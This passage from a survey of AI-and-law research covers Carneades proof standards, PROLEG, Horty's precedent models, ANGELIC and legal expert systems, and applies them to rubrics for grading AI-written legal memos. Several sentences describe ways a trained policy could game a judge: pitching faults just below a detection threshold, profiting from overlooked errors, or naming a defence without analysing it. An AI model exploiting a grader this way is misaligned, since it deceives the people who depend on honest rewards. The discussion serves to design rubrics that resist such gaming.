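|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | If acceptable | Yes | If not acceptable |
| Questioned | If acceptable | If acceptable | If not acceptable |
| Accepted | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rejected | No | No | Yes |

An argument is applicable if it passes the test for each of its premises. A statement is acceptable if the applicable arguments for and against it meet the statement's proof standard. A premise may depend on other arguments, so the program works through the whole network. Gordon and colleagues forbid circular arguments and prove that, without them, every statement gets exactly one verdict.

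The 2007 model ranks arguments without numbers. Its strictest standard, dialectical validity, requires an applicable argument for the statement and none against it. Gordon and Walton's *A Formal Model of Legal Proof Standards and Burdens* defines standards closer to those of American courts. These standards use weights between 0 and 1 that an audience, such as a jury, assigns to the arguments. Let *p* be the weight of the strongest applicable argument for a statement and *c* the weight of the strongest one against it, or 0 if there is none. All the standards require at least one applicable argument in favour.

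| Proof standard | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | None |
| Preponderance of the evidence | *p* > *c* |
| Clear and convincing evidence | *p* > *c*, *p* > α and *p* − *c* > β |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | All of the above and *c* < γ |

### A trade secret that may have been public

For example, a client claims a trade secret. The argument for the claim has two ordinary premises, that the client took reasonable measures to keep the information secret and that the information is valuable because others do not know it. The argument also assumes that the statute is valid law, and it has an exception for information that was already public. In this example, the defendant concedes both ordinary premises.

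At first, nobody has argued that the information was public, so the exception is not acceptable and the trade secret claim stands. The defendant then calls a witness who remembers reading the information in a trade magazine. No argument opposes this testimony, so it meets the preponderance standard and the claim fails. Finally, the client calls the magazine's editor, who testifies that it never printed the information.

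The result now depends on the weights, the standard of proof and the burden of proof. The table shows whether Carneades accepts that the client had a trade secret, with α set at 0.5 and β at 0.3 for illustration. The last column replaces the exception with an ordinary premise, "the information was not public", so the client has to prove it.

| Weight of "public" / "not public" | Exception, scintilla | Exception, preponderance | Exception, clear and convincing | Ordinary premise, preponderance |
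|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | No | No | No | No |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, the client's claim survives when the standard for the exception is raised, because 0.6 exceeds 0.4 by too little to meet the higher standard. In the third row, the evidence is balanced, and the two preponderance columns differ only in who has to prove the point. Under the American jury instructions, the plaintiff must prove secrecy, so the last column is closest to the law.

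### Two burdens and a disputed repair

The law distinguishes the burden of production, which is the duty to offer enough evidence to raise a point, from the burden of persuasion, which decides who loses if the court is unconvinced at the end. In a Californian murder trial, the accused has to produce some evidence of self-defence. The prosecution then has to persuade the jury that the killing was not self-defence.

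Gordon and colleagues model this by changing the proof standard during the trial. In their example, one witness says the victim attacked the accused with a knife, and another says the accused had time to run away. If the two testimonies are equally strong, self-defence succeeds in a criminal trial but fails in a civil one. They cite O.J. Simpson, who was acquitted in his criminal trial but lost the civil case over the same killings.

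Prakken and Sartor object that this makes an acceptable self-defence claim look as if the accused had met a burden of persuasion that the law never imposed. A Carneades user can instead turn "no self-defence" into an ordinary premise once the accused has offered some evidence. But then the prosecution cannot win merely by discrediting the knife witness, because it must also argue for the new premise.

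Their solution builds the standard of proof into the definition of defeat. To win outright on a point that needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, the prosecution's argument must outweigh the rebuttal by a margin β, which they set at 0.8. An argument of weight 0.95 against self-defence defeats one of weight 0.05 in favour, since 0.95 exceeds 0.05 plus the margin, or 0.85. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the arguments defeat each other and the prosecution has not justified punishment.

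Prakken and Sartor also separate two consequences of failing to prove a statement. Normally the statement remains unproven, but with an "inverted" burden, the court treats the opposite as true. In Italian malpractice cases, doctors have to prove that they were not negligent, so a doctor counts as negligent if the evidence is balanced. Rubric designers face the same choice when the grader can't tell whether a citation is genuine. They can withhold the credit for a supported claim, or treat the citation as fake and subtract points.

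### PROLEG: who must prove what

Japanese judges developed the theory of presupposed ultimate facts, which allocates the burden of proof in civil cases. Ken Satoh's *論理プログラミングによる要件事実論の実装* describes it as a guide to reasoning with incomplete information. Courts need such a guide because they have to decide cases even when evidence is lacking, as Kawasaki, Moriguchi and Takahashi explain. Satoh and colleagues encoded the theory in PROLEG, an extension of Prolog for lawyers who would struggle to write Prolog.

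A PROLEG program lists general rules and, separately, their exceptions. One example from NII, Japan's National Institute of Informatics, concerns a landlord who cancels a lease because the tenant sublet the property without permission. Translated and condensed, it reads:

```
cancellation  <=  lease(landlord, tenant),
                  handover(landlord, tenant),
                  sublease(tenant, subtenant),
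                  handover(tenant, subtenant),
                  use_by(subtenant),
                  notice_of_cancellation(landlord, tenant)

exception(cancellation, landlord_consented)
exception(cancellation, no_breach_of_trust)
exception(no_breach_of_trust, facts_against_that_finding)
```

The landlord has to prove the six conditions. The tenant can then prove that the landlord consented, or show circumstances in which the subletting did not breach the landlord's trust. The landlord can answer the latter with further facts. Let *L* be 1 if the landlord proves all six conditions, *c* be 1 if the tenant proves consent, *t* be 1 if the tenant proves the excusing circumstances, and *o* be 1 if the landlord proves the facts against them. Anything unproven counts as 0:

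$$\text{cancellation}=L\,(1-c)\,\bigl(1-t(1-o)\bigr)$$

If *L* and *t* are 1 and the others are 0, the tenant keeps the lease. If *o* is also 1, the landlord's cancellation stands again. PROLEG relies on negation as failure, like the nationality program, but its layout shows which party each gap in the evidence hurts. Unlike Carneades, it has no weights, so the court must decide whether a party has proved a fact before the program can use it.

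### Burdens in a rubric

The three premise types correspond to three ways of handling silence in a memo, or a fault the judge does not find:

| Type | Criterion for a damages analysis | Result if the judge finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | Shows the calculation behind the figure | No credit |
| Assumption | Establishes that the client owned the information | Credit, unless the problem puts ownership in doubt |
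| Exception | Counts the same loss twice | Credit stands |

Gordon and colleagues place the burden of production on the party with better access to the evidence. In training, the rubric should therefore require the policy to show a calculation or quote the passage of a case that supports its point, since it can easily do so. Double counting works better as an exception, because the policy cannot show that a memo contains none anywhere. The drawback, as with the criterion "contains no legal errors", is that the policy benefits when the judge overlooks a fault.

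An exception should cancel only the credit it applies to. In the four-criterion rubric from the first section, a memo that is perfect except for double counting would lose the 0.20 for damages and keep 0.80. If the problem includes a reason to count both losses, such as two separate thefts, an exception to the exception restores the credit.

Criteria could also have different thresholds, like proof standards. Suppose the judge estimates a probability *q* that a memo contains a disqualifying fault. Wrongly cancelling the credit does harm *h*, and missing a real fault does harm *m*. Cancelling is better on average if *qm* > (1 − *q*)*h*, or

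$$q>\frac{h}{h+m}$$

If a wrongful cancellation is four times as harmful as a missed fault, the threshold is 0.8. The threshold works only if the judge's estimates are accurate. A policy may also learn to write faults that the judge rates just below it, at 0.75.

Very low thresholds have a different problem. Gordon and Walton acknowledge that almost any argument, even a worthless one, might seem to meet the scintilla standard, and they rely on the opposing party to attack such arguments. Grading with a rubric usually involves no opposing party. If a memo meets the criterion "raises reverse engineering" whenever it contains the phrase, the policy can earn the point by naming the defence without analysing it.

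### Where the strengths come from

Carneades calculates what follows from the strengths of arguments, but it does not calculate the strengths themselves. The 2007 model takes the ranking of arguments as given, and in a criminal trial the jury decides it. Gordon and Walton set no values for α, β or γ. They reject a probabilistic reading of the standards because the parties rarely have the necessary statistics and the arguments are rarely independent. Prakken and Sartor use numbers only as shorthand for judgements such as "much stronger". Yet in the trade-secret table, changing a value from 0.6 to 0.5 reverses the result under the preponderance standard. A designer who has chosen a structure for a rubric therefore still has to find sound weights and thresholds.

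Thresholds also discard the margin by which a point passed. Suppose a plaintiff proves each of five elements by 0.6 to 0.4. Carneades treats every element as established and accepts the claim. If 0.6 were instead the probability that each element was true, and the elements were independent, the chance that all five were true would be 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.08. Gates that depend on a long chain of narrow passes can be just as misleading.

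### Do weak arguments add up?

The standards compare only the strongest argument on each side. Three witnesses of weight 0.4 therefore lose to one of weight 0.5, however well their accounts agree. Combining several arguments for one conclusion is called accrual, and Gordon and Walton deliberately avoid doing this by adding the weights.

They take their reasons from Prakken, who gives the example of someone deciding whether to go jogging. Heat and rain are each reasons not to go, but rain on a hot day may be pleasant, so together they can be a weaker reason than either alone, or even a reason to go. Agreement between two witnesses normally strengthens a case, but their agreement may weaken it if they belong to a group whose members are more likely to confirm one another's false statements than their true ones. Prakken also requires that flawed arguments be left out of the combination, and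 that arguments no longer count individually once they are combined.

Carneades can represent a combination of reasons as a single argument with several premises, and the audience gives that argument a new weight. This allows for any interaction between them, but five reasons have 31 possible combinations, and a jury would have to judge each one that mattered.

A flat rubric makes the opposite choice and adds everything. If each weak defence earns 1 point and the decisive one earns 4, a memo with six weak defences beats a memo that has only the decisive one. Taking the maximum would fix this but would give no credit for a second good argument. A cap is a reasonable compromise:

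$$\text{credit for weak defences}=\min(3,\;\text{number of sound weak defences})$$

The six weak defences then earn 3 points, fewer than the decisive one does. A cap cannot represent reasons that cancel each other, like the heat and the rain, so the designer needs a separate rule for them.

### Few tests on real disputes

IBP's designers reported how many of 186 cases it predicted correctly, but there is no comparable figure for the work on arguments and burdens. Gordon and colleagues do not claim that their standards match legal ones, and they say the model still needs experiments with realistic cases. The murder trial is a constructed example. The project report in KAKEN, a Japanese database of research grants, describes a check that PROLEG's reasoning matched that of lawyers on textbook questions. Law graduates later checked a much larger PROLEG rule base against multiple-choice questions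 from the Japanese bar examination. Such questions test the rules well, but they do not test how facts are established, because the facts are given.

Researchers analysed some real disputes by hand. *Thirty years of Artificial Intelligence and Law: overviews* (Araszkiewicz, Bench-Capon and colleagues, 2022) describes a detailed analysis of the evidence against Sacco and Vanzetti. Sartor and colleagues describe a 2012 journal issue that applied several methods to *Popov v Hayashi*, a dispute over a record-setting home-run baseball. These studies show that the formalisms can express complicated arguments, but not how often different analysts would produce the same structure or whether using one would help a court decide better. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) still lists testing in judicial settings as an open challenge.

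For a more direct test, a reward designer could have lawyers grade a set of memos, some with a missing calculation and some with a hidden double count. The designer could score the same memos twice, once treating each point as an ordinary premise and once treating it as an exception. If both sets of scores match the lawyers' grades equally well, the simpler version is enough.

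## Precedent as a constraint and conditions for accepting an issue, 2011 to 2022

Under the doctrine of precedent, courts must decide new cases consistently with old ones. HYPO and CATO find precedents to argue from, and IBP uses them to predict the winner, but none of these programs defines when a precedent requires a court to reach a particular decision. In 2011 the philosopher John Horty proposed two definitions, the result model and the reason model. A few years later, researchers at the University of Liverpool used a different formalism, in which every issue has its own written condition for acceptance.

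### When a precedent settles a new case

In the result model, a precedent settles a new case if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won the precedent. This means the new case contains every factor that favoured the winner in the precedent and no factor for the loser that the precedent lacked.

The reason model looks at the reason the court gave, which may include only some of the winner's factors. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, write a precedent as a set of factors *s*, a reason *X* and a winner. Let *L(s)* be the factors in *s* that favour the loser. The decision ranks a set *Y* of factors for the winning side above a set *Z* for the losing side under this condition:

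$$Z <_c Y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad Z\subseteq L(s)\ \text{ and }\ X\subseteq Y$$

So the court's reason, alone or with other factors for the winner, outweighs any combination of the loser's factors in that case. The same side must win a new case if the case contains all of *X* and its factors for the other side all come from *L(s)*. The result model is the special case in which *X* includes every factor for the winner.

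A set of precedents is inconsistent if it ranks some *Y* above some *Z* and also ranks *Z* above *Y*. For two decisions with opposite winners, the definitions reduce to a short test. The decisions conflict exactly when each court's reason was also present in the other case:

$$X_1\subseteq s_2\quad\text{and}\quad X_2\subseteq s_1$$

Liu and colleagues illustrate the models with the facts of *Deceived* and *NoMeasures*, two of the invented cases that Bench-Capon uses. In both, the plaintiff had disclosed the information to outsiders, and others could obtain it elsewhere. In *Deceived*, the court ruled for the plaintiff, who had taken security measures, because of the defendant's deception. In *NoMeasures*, the court ruled against the plaintiff because of the disclosure, despite the defendant's bribery. The two decisions are consistent, since *NoMeasures* involved no deception. The table applies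 them to four new cases.

| Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, security measures | Obtainable elsewhere | Plaintiff | Plaintiff |
| Deception | Disclosed to outsiders | Open | Plaintiff |
| Bribery | Disclosed to outsiders | Open | Defendant |
| Bribery, security measures | Disclosed to outsiders, could be reverse-engineered | Open | Open |

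The last row is *Bribed*, the case that CATO's arguments left undecided. The court may find for either side, but precedent still limits the reasons it can give. If it found for the plaintiff because of the bribery alone, its decision would conflict with *NoMeasures*, where the disclosure outweighed the defendant's bribery. The court could instead rely on the security measures, either alone or together with the bribery. Horty and Bench-Capon (2012) point out in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* that a reason with more factors constrains later courts less.

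### Whose reason is it?

Applying the reason model requires identifying the court's reason. Horty and Bench-Capon assume that this reason is clear and that each case has only one, though they acknowledge that courts rarely state their rule explicitly. The Lynchburg Lemonade case shows why this step matters. Mason had taken security measures and had a unique product, while the distillery argued that others could easily duplicate the recipe. In the result model, Mason's victory helps only later plaintiffs who also have a unique product. Bench-Capon notes that the court did not mention uniqueness when it discussed duplication, and concludes that the security measures alone outweighed the ease of duplication.

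On that reading, the plaintiff in *Bribed* could cite Mason's case only if the court compares the two cases issue by issue. Mason won because the distillery broke a confidence, whereas the defendant in *Bribed* used improper means. This difference is enough to distinguish the cases if the court compares them as wholes, but it is irrelevant to the single issue of whether the information was valuable.

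Dividing cases up can also change what precedent requires. In *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon reports Ilaria Canavotto and Horty's finding that some cases have a settled outcome under a hierarchy of factors but not under a plain list, and others the reverse. Bench-Capon himself thinks intermediate factors should help explain a decision but not constrain it. These models describe what consistency would require, and Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021) caution that actual courts may not respect the constraint.

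### An order without weights

Each precedent adds a few comparisons between sets of factors, and together these comparisons form a partial order. Nobody has to assign numerical weights, and the number of factors on each side has no effect. Horty and Bench-Capon argue that this number should be ignored because it depends partly on the analyst, who may describe the same facts with one factor or several. The same objection applies to a flat rubric, because splitting a criterion in two without adjusting the weights doubles its influence.

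Both models, however, leave many cases undecided. The example has three factors per side, which allow 49 combinations with at least one factor on each side. *Deceived* and *NoMeasures* settle 8 of them in the result model and 16 in the reason model. *Combining A Fortiori Reasoning and a Similarity Measure in Case-Based Reasoning*, a master's thesis from Utrecht, adds a measure of similarity between cases because the result model alone left a significant number undecided.

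The models' conclusions rest mainly on the assumption that a decision never turns against a side because that side gained a favourable factor or its opponent lost one. Liu and colleagues prove that a set of precedents is consistent exactly when some complete decision rule satisfies this assumption and agrees with every precedent. A weighted sum with positive weights for one side's factors and negative weights for the other's satisfies the assumption, but so do many other rules.

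Some consistent sets of decisions cannot be reproduced by a weighted sum of features. Suppose a lawyer approves one memo because its sound secrecy analysis (*a*) outweighs a missing damages estimate (*c*), and approves another because its sound analysis of the taking (*b*) outweighs its poor citations (*d*). The lawyer then rejects a memo with all four features because the two faults together make it unusable. These decisions are consistent under the reason model, since neither approved memo had both faults. But weights for the four features would have to satisfy *a* > *c*, *b* > *d* and *c* + *d* > *a* + *b*, which is impossible.

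The assumption that a factor's direction is fixed fails when another factor changes it. Heat and rain, for example, are each a reason not to go jogging, but together they can be a reason to go. Horty and Bench-Capon would treat "hot and wet" as a third factor with its own direction. A rubric's author could similarly list "estimates damages without establishing a trade secret" as a separate fault, even though a damages estimate is normally a strength.

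### How consistent are real data?

Researchers have measured consistency mainly on machine-learning datasets, where each row can stand for a decided case. Horty had already extended the result model to dimensions, so that a precedent settles a new case if the new case is at least as strong on every dimension. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, wrote software that applies this version to several datasets, and counted how many cases had an outcome that no other case contradicted.

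| Data | Cases | What the outcome records | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 5,873 | Whether a person reoffended within two years | 8.1% |
| COMPAS ages and prior offences, relabelled | 907 | A simple rule's prediction of reoffending | 100% |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | Whether the code requires repair of the damage | 98.6% |
| Welfare benefit | 99,988 | Whether all six conditions hold | 48.5% |
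| Welfare benefit, simplified | 96,348 | Whether five simpler conditions hold | 100% |

COMPAS is a commercial tool for assessing the risk that someone will reoffend, and the data describe people it assessed. Their consistency is so low partly because a few unusual cases conflict with thousands of others. One is a 23-year-old man with 11 prior offences who did not reoffend. Under the result model, nobody with a lower apparent risk on every dimension should have reoffended either, but 1,765 of the 4,036 people in that group did. As van Woerkom and colleagues explain, one person's behaviour sets no precedent for anyone else's. Predictions by a fixed rule can follow precedent, and the relabelled data are fully consistent.

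The welfare data are inconsistent for another reason. The effect of distance depends on the type of patient, so distance has no fixed direction. When van Woerkom's team removed distance, patient type and sex, consistency rose to 100%. Even in a less problematic dataset of fictional telephone customers, using a different statistical method to choose the directions raised consistency from 59.2% to 95.6%.

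None of these datasets consists of court decisions, so the percentages do not show how consistently courts follow precedent. They also do not measure coverage, the share of new cases that the old ones settle. Van Woerkom and colleagues mention that the Dutch national police built the model into a system that helps staff classify web shops, with a person involved in the decision.

### Rankings from lawyers' decisions

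A reward designer could collect precedents by asking lawyers to approve or reject memos and to name the strengths or faults that decided each case. Suppose a lawyer approves a memo because of its secrecy analysis, despite a missing damages estimate and poor citations. Any other memo on the same problem should then pass too if its secrecy analysis is sound and it has no faults beyond those two. If another lawyer rejects such a memo because of its citations, the two decisions conflict. The designer can then ask the lawyers to explain, whereas averaging their grades would hide the disagreement. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives a legal example in which one precedent requires a win for the plaintiff and another a win for the defendant, and the facts alone do not determine which to follow.

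The designer may not need many decisions. A precedent is redundant if another one already settles its outcome, and van Woerkom and colleagues call the others "landmarks". Only 6 of the 907 relabelled COMPAS cases are landmarks, and they settle everything the full set settles. The most informative memos are therefore those that barely pass or barely fail.

Training requires a ranking of nearly all memos, so the partial order works better as a check on a reward than as a replacement for it. For each approval, the combined weight of the strengths the lawyer named must exceed that of the memo's faults. Each rejection gives the opposite inequality. A standard solver can find weights that satisfy all these inequalities or prove that none exist. If no such weights exist and the decisions are consistent, the rubric needs a gate or some other interaction.

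Such comparisons are safe only if each criterion always counts in the same direction. Discussing punitive damages strengthens a memo if the defendant acted with malice but is padding otherwise, much as the effect of distance varies in the welfare data. The designer should compare memos on the same problem, or at least on problems where the same criteria apply.

### A condition for every node

Horty's models compare sets of factors, but they do not say how an issue depends on its factors when precedents are missing. An abstract dialectical framework states this directly. In Dung's frameworks, every argument has to pass the same test, which is that something defeats all its attackers. *Abstract Dialectical Frameworks for Legal Reasoning*, by Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, describes the replacement of that test with a separate one for each node. Formally, a framework consists of a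 set of statements *S*, a set of links *L* between them, and for each statement *s* an acceptance condition

$$C_s: 2^{\mathrm{par}(s)}\to\{\text{true},\text{false}\}$$

where par(*s*) is the set of statements with a link to *s*. In a legal hierarchy, these are the factors or issues directly below it. The condition returns a verdict for every combination of them.

ANGELIC is a method for building such a framework from a body of case law. Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2016), in *A Methodology for Designing Systems to Reason with Legal Cases*, first applied it to CATO's factors, with IBP's model of the issues at the top. They wrote conditions for 18 nodes, including these four. The program tries each node's lines in order, and the first one that applies decides the node.

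```
Claim succeeds
    ACCEPT if trade secret AND misappropriated
              AND NOT defendant has ownership rights
    REJECT

Misappropriated
    ACCEPT if confidential relationship AND information used
    ACCEPT if improper means
    REJECT

Notice of confidentiality
    REJECT if confidentiality waived            (F23d)
    ACCEPT if defendant knew it was confidential (F21p)
    ACCEPT if restricted materials used          (F14p)
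    REJECT if agreement not specific             (F5d)
    ACCEPT if agreed not to disclose             (F4p)
    ACCEPT if noncompetition agreement           (F13p)
    REJECT

Information used
    ACCEPT if identical products                 (F18p)
    ACCEPT if competitive advantage              (F8p)
    ACCEPT if employee brought tools             (F7p)
    REJECT if independently generated            (F17d)
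    ACCEPT
```

The order of the lines expresses priority. A waiver defeats every ground for notice of confidentiality. A vague agreement defeats only the two grounds that rest on an agreement, so it comes below the defendant's own knowledge. With 1 for a factor that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the node amounts to

$$\text{notice}=(1-F_{23})\max\bigl(F_{21},\,F_{14},\,(1-F_5)\max(F_4,F_{13})\bigr)$$

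A weighted sum could reproduce this one node's verdicts. It would pass any total above zero, with weights of 1 for F4p and F13p, -3 for F5d, 4 for F21p and F14p, and -11 for F23d. But a lawyer can check the ordered list against the law far more easily than the six weights.

The last line of each condition is a default. A claim cannot succeed unless the information was used, but "Information used" defaults to acceptance because most of the precedents had no factors on the point. Al-Abdulkarim's team inferred that the parties had usually not disputed it.

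### From 25 correct cases to 31

Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues tested the program on the 32 trade-secret cases that AGATHA had used. It decided 25 correctly, or 78%, about the same as CATO's rate in the IBP experiments. All seven errors were in cases the plaintiff had won, including Mason's. Since plaintiffs won 22 of the 32, a program that always chose the plaintiff would have scored 69%.

The mistakes were easy to trace. In five of the seven cases, others could have reverse-engineered the product (F16d), and under the conditions this was enough to show that the information was available elsewhere and so not a trade secret. The researchers reread the opinions and found exceptions for unique products and for the use of restricted materials. They then reconsidered the factors in two other cases.

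| Version | Correct out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Conditions based on CATO's hierarchy | 25 |
| With the two exceptions to F16d | 29 |
| With different factors in *Goldberg* and *Mineral Deposits* | 31 |

In *Goldberg*, the information had appeared in a public forum, but the court held that the defendant could not rely on a lawful source it had not used. Al-Abdulkarim's team could either remove the public-disclosure factor from the case or make the defendant's knowledge of confidentiality an exception to it. No other case had both factors, so the precedents gave no basis for choosing. Correcting the one remaining error, *Space Aero*, would have required two changes to the case's factors. The analysts had recorded that the plaintiff took no security measures, but the court found its precautions reasonably sufficient.

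The researchers made the repairs after seeing which cases were wrong and tested them on the same cases, so the 31 does not estimate accuracy on new cases. Even the 25 may be too high, since they had chosen some defaults by looking at the precedents. They acknowledge that a practical system would need a larger set of test cases to guard against over-fitting, which means fitting known cases so closely that performance on others suffers.

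The score can miss differences in reasoning, as Mason's case shows. The 2016 repair finds for Mason because the product was unique, while Bench-Capon's later reading does so because of the security measures. Both produce the right winner, but they differ on *Bribed*, where the plaintiff had taken security measures and did not have a unique product. With only the two exceptions in the table, the 2016 program would find for the defendant, while the later reading removes the program's objection to the secret's value. A designer who repairs a rubric until it matches a fixed set of lawyers' grades can likewise end up with the wrong rule, and should set aside some graded memos to test each repair.

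### Other areas of law, and the work involved

The same 2016 paper covers two smaller domains. Using an existing analysis of the factors, the program correctly decided all five cases about hunted animals and the disputed baseball. For the American rule that lets police search a vehicle without a warrant in some circumstances, the researchers identified 31 base-level factors from the opinions, and the program decided nine of ten cases correctly. Because there were three times as many factors as cases, and the researchers wrote the conditions from those same ten opinions, this result mainly confirms that the code follows the analysis.

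In the tenth case, *California v. Acevedo* (1991), the program applied a rule that the Supreme Court abandoned in that decision. The rule, set by earlier decisions, barred police from searching a closed container in a car without a warrant if they had grounds to search only the container. A program that ignores dates cannot decide both the earlier cases and *Acevedo* correctly, because they follow different law, and rubrics need dates for the same reason.

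Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and colleagues, in *Noise Induced Hearing Loss*, also describe a full-scale application of ANGELIC for Weightmans, a British law firm that advises employers and insurers on whether to settle or contest workers' claims for damaged hearing. The method draws on statutes, cases, commentaries and training materials, and an expert guides the analysis and validates the result. One node concerns the employer's breach of duty. It accepts a breach unless the employer warned the employee of the risks, had methods to reduce noise, marked protection zones, monitored workers' health and assessed the risks.

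The 2016 paper calls the translation into Prolog quick and easy, but Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues later wrote in *Implementing ANGELIC Designs Using Logiak* that it had taken considerable effort and produced poor code, and that the hearing-loss program had needed a custom interface. They rebuilt that program in Logiak, a tool that lets experts enter questions and conditions without writing code, and found that this mostly meant copying out the design. Rebuilding the trade-secret program raised 15 queries about its design, most of them minor. Both new versions gave "fully correct results", but they were checked only against the earlier programs, so the tests did not measure how often either version agrees with a court. Weightmans gave positive feedback on the hearing-loss program.

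### A local rule for each group of criteria

Acceptance conditions return only true or false. For the trade-secret program, Atkinson and colleagues also let some factors have a magnitude, such as the strength of security measures on a scale from 0 to 10. They replaced the written conditions with twelve standard patterns, most of which combine two values into one. Four of these would suit a rubric, with scores from 0 to 1:

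| Criteria in a memo | Pattern | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the secret; analyses the secrecy measures | And | The lower of the two |
| Proves breach of confidence; proves improper means | Or | The higher of the two |
| Depth of the damages analysis; clarity of its presentation | Sum | Weighted total |
| Estimates damages; counts the same loss twice | Exception | 0 if the fault exceeds a threshold, otherwise the score for the estimate |

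Under the "And" pattern, a memo that scores 0.9 for identifying the secret and 0.4 for analysing the measures gets 0.4, and its score rises only if the analysis of the measures improves. Horty's models avoid numbers, but here sums need weights and exceptions need thresholds. Atkinson's team set them equal throughout, so their project gives no guidance on how to choose them.

Local rules make a rubric easier to maintain. A lawyer can check the secrecy node without reading the damages node, and a designer can replace one condition and see which results above it change. The graph-based rewards of 2026 use a similar structure. But a mistake in one node can decide the whole result, as a mistake in F16d did in five cases. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues think CATO is more robust to such mistakes because it considers all the factors together, so a strong combination of other factors might outweigh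 the faulty one. Before training, a designer can look for nodes that could decide the result alone by failing one criterion at a time, as when measuring failure score retention, and asking a lawyer to review any failure that brings the reward close to zero.

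## Why legal expert systems and encoded statutes failed in use, 1980s to 2023

Most of the programs described so far ran in research groups, on cases the researchers had prepared. In the 1980s developers also built legal expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a user's answers and give advice. In a paper based on a 1990 report to the Council of Europe, Susskind described tasks for such systems that ranged from guiding users through complex legal issues to compiling documents and managing the flow of cases.

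Few legal expert systems reached the public. Capper and Susskind released one that did, the Latent Damage System, in 1988. It dealt with damage that nobody notices until some time after it occurs. Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, notes that it covered six pages of dense legislation and that its intended users were experts. By 2000 most developers had dropped the term "legal expert system" for the more modest "decision support".

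### Getting the rules and keeping them current

Leith recalls research funders who thought a developer could build an expert system simply by translating legislation into a formal language, or by taking some experts away for a few days to lay out their rules. The second method, known as knowledge acquisition, proved expensive because specialists could not put everything they knew into rules. When Leith and John Morison interviewed barristers, they heard about knowledge that a few days of listing an Act's rules would miss. The barristers valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of the substantive law, because procedure is how a lawyer gets a client's case moving. One said that fancy arguments are no help if the client is lying, and another said that almost every case depends on the judge.

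Capper was a respected specialist who had also been a programmer, which presumably saved some of this work on the Latent Damage System, but few areas of law have such a person. There was also less to collect because the legislation was only six pages long.

Encoded statutes must be updated after their first release. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports more than 20 amendments to Australian social security legislation since 1980. Even if an amendment changes only one definition, someone must find every rule that uses it, as the nationality group had to do when a date was added to "is a parent of".

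A program that applies the law has to keep the old rules too. *Lessons in lawfulness* (Anderson, 2023), a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, examines how Australia's benefits agency apportioned people's income before the law changed on 7 December 2020. A tribunal had sent some of the resulting debts back for recalculation, and a program that held only the current rules could not have recalculated them.

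### Leith's critique and the replies

Leith first attacked the field in a 1986 article, *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*, aimed mainly at the Imperial College group behind the nationality program. One of his objections is that the group ignored philosophers' long-standing argument that the formal "if ... then" does not match the ordinary meaning of "if". This objection is weak, because a program only has to draw the right conclusions from its conditions, and the nationality program's worst problem came from "not". Leith also wrongly calls the program's rules counterfactuals, since they do not describe what would have happened in other circumstances.

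Leith's objection about the nature of law has more force. Lawyers develop a position by confronting someone else's, so the law that matters in a dispute is often the part the two sides disagree about. He imagines two users who walk into court, each with a printout that says they should win. This is a good argument against a program that issues a single verdict, but a much weaker one against HYPO or Carneades, which construct or evaluate arguments for both sides.

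Leith's third criticism is that hardly anyone used the systems. MYCIN, a medical program that did well in the laboratory and inspired many legal projects, went unused on hospital wards. CASE, a program to help magistrates decide sentences, never got past the demonstration stage. Leith thinks its designer misjudged what magistrates wanted, since they already felt able to sentence people without a computer.

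Robert Kowalski replied to Leith's critique in *The Guardian* in 1987. According to Leith, Marek Sergot's later portrait of Kowalski suggested that Leith was wrong on most or all counts. Another response from the AI field was that Leith had misunderstood the projects' purpose but was right that the people writing the rules knew too little law. Leith feels partly vindicated by Kowalski's 2001 admission that logic programming had failed to replace conventional programming languages. But that admission concerns programming in general and does not show that logic programming suits statutes badly.

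Susskind's *Legal Informatics* (2010), published in the same journal issue as Leith's account, puts more of the responsibility on lawyers, who in his view had adapted too little to the technology. Both explanations are about demand, and neither shows how often the programs got the law right, which can't be inferred from how widely they were used.

### Three lawyers encode the same Act

To study accuracy, Witt, Huggins and colleagues had three legally trained research assistants separately encode the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act in late 2020 (*Encoding legislation*, 2023). The assistants used Turnip, a language for defeasible rules that can also mark a conclusion as obligatory, permitted or prohibited.

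In the first week they encoded four exceptions to copyright infringement, such as fair dealing for research or study. Each had up to 7.5 hours and could not talk to the others. The second week began with a two-hour meeting to agree on the "atoms", the basic statements that the rules combine. They then encoded three other sections, again separately. For the sets of atoms or rules *A* and *B* that two people wrote, the similarity is

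$$\text{similarity}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{\tfrac12\left(|A|+|B|\right)}$$

The table gives the average over the three pairs of coders. "Cleaned" means after the researchers had standardised names and tenses and repaired badly formed rules.

| | Week 1 | Week 1, cleaned | Week 2 | Week 2, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms | 4.3% | 39.6% | 57.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules | 0% | 16.9% | 1.0% | 38.7% |

The measure compares text, so it understates legal agreement. "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two, and the measure counts the two versions as different even though they mean the same thing. Shared atoms rose partly because everyone could copy names from one file in the second week. The provisions also changed between the weeks, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the meeting. Even after the coders agreed on a vocabulary and the researchers tidied the results, fewer than two-fifths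 of the rules matched.

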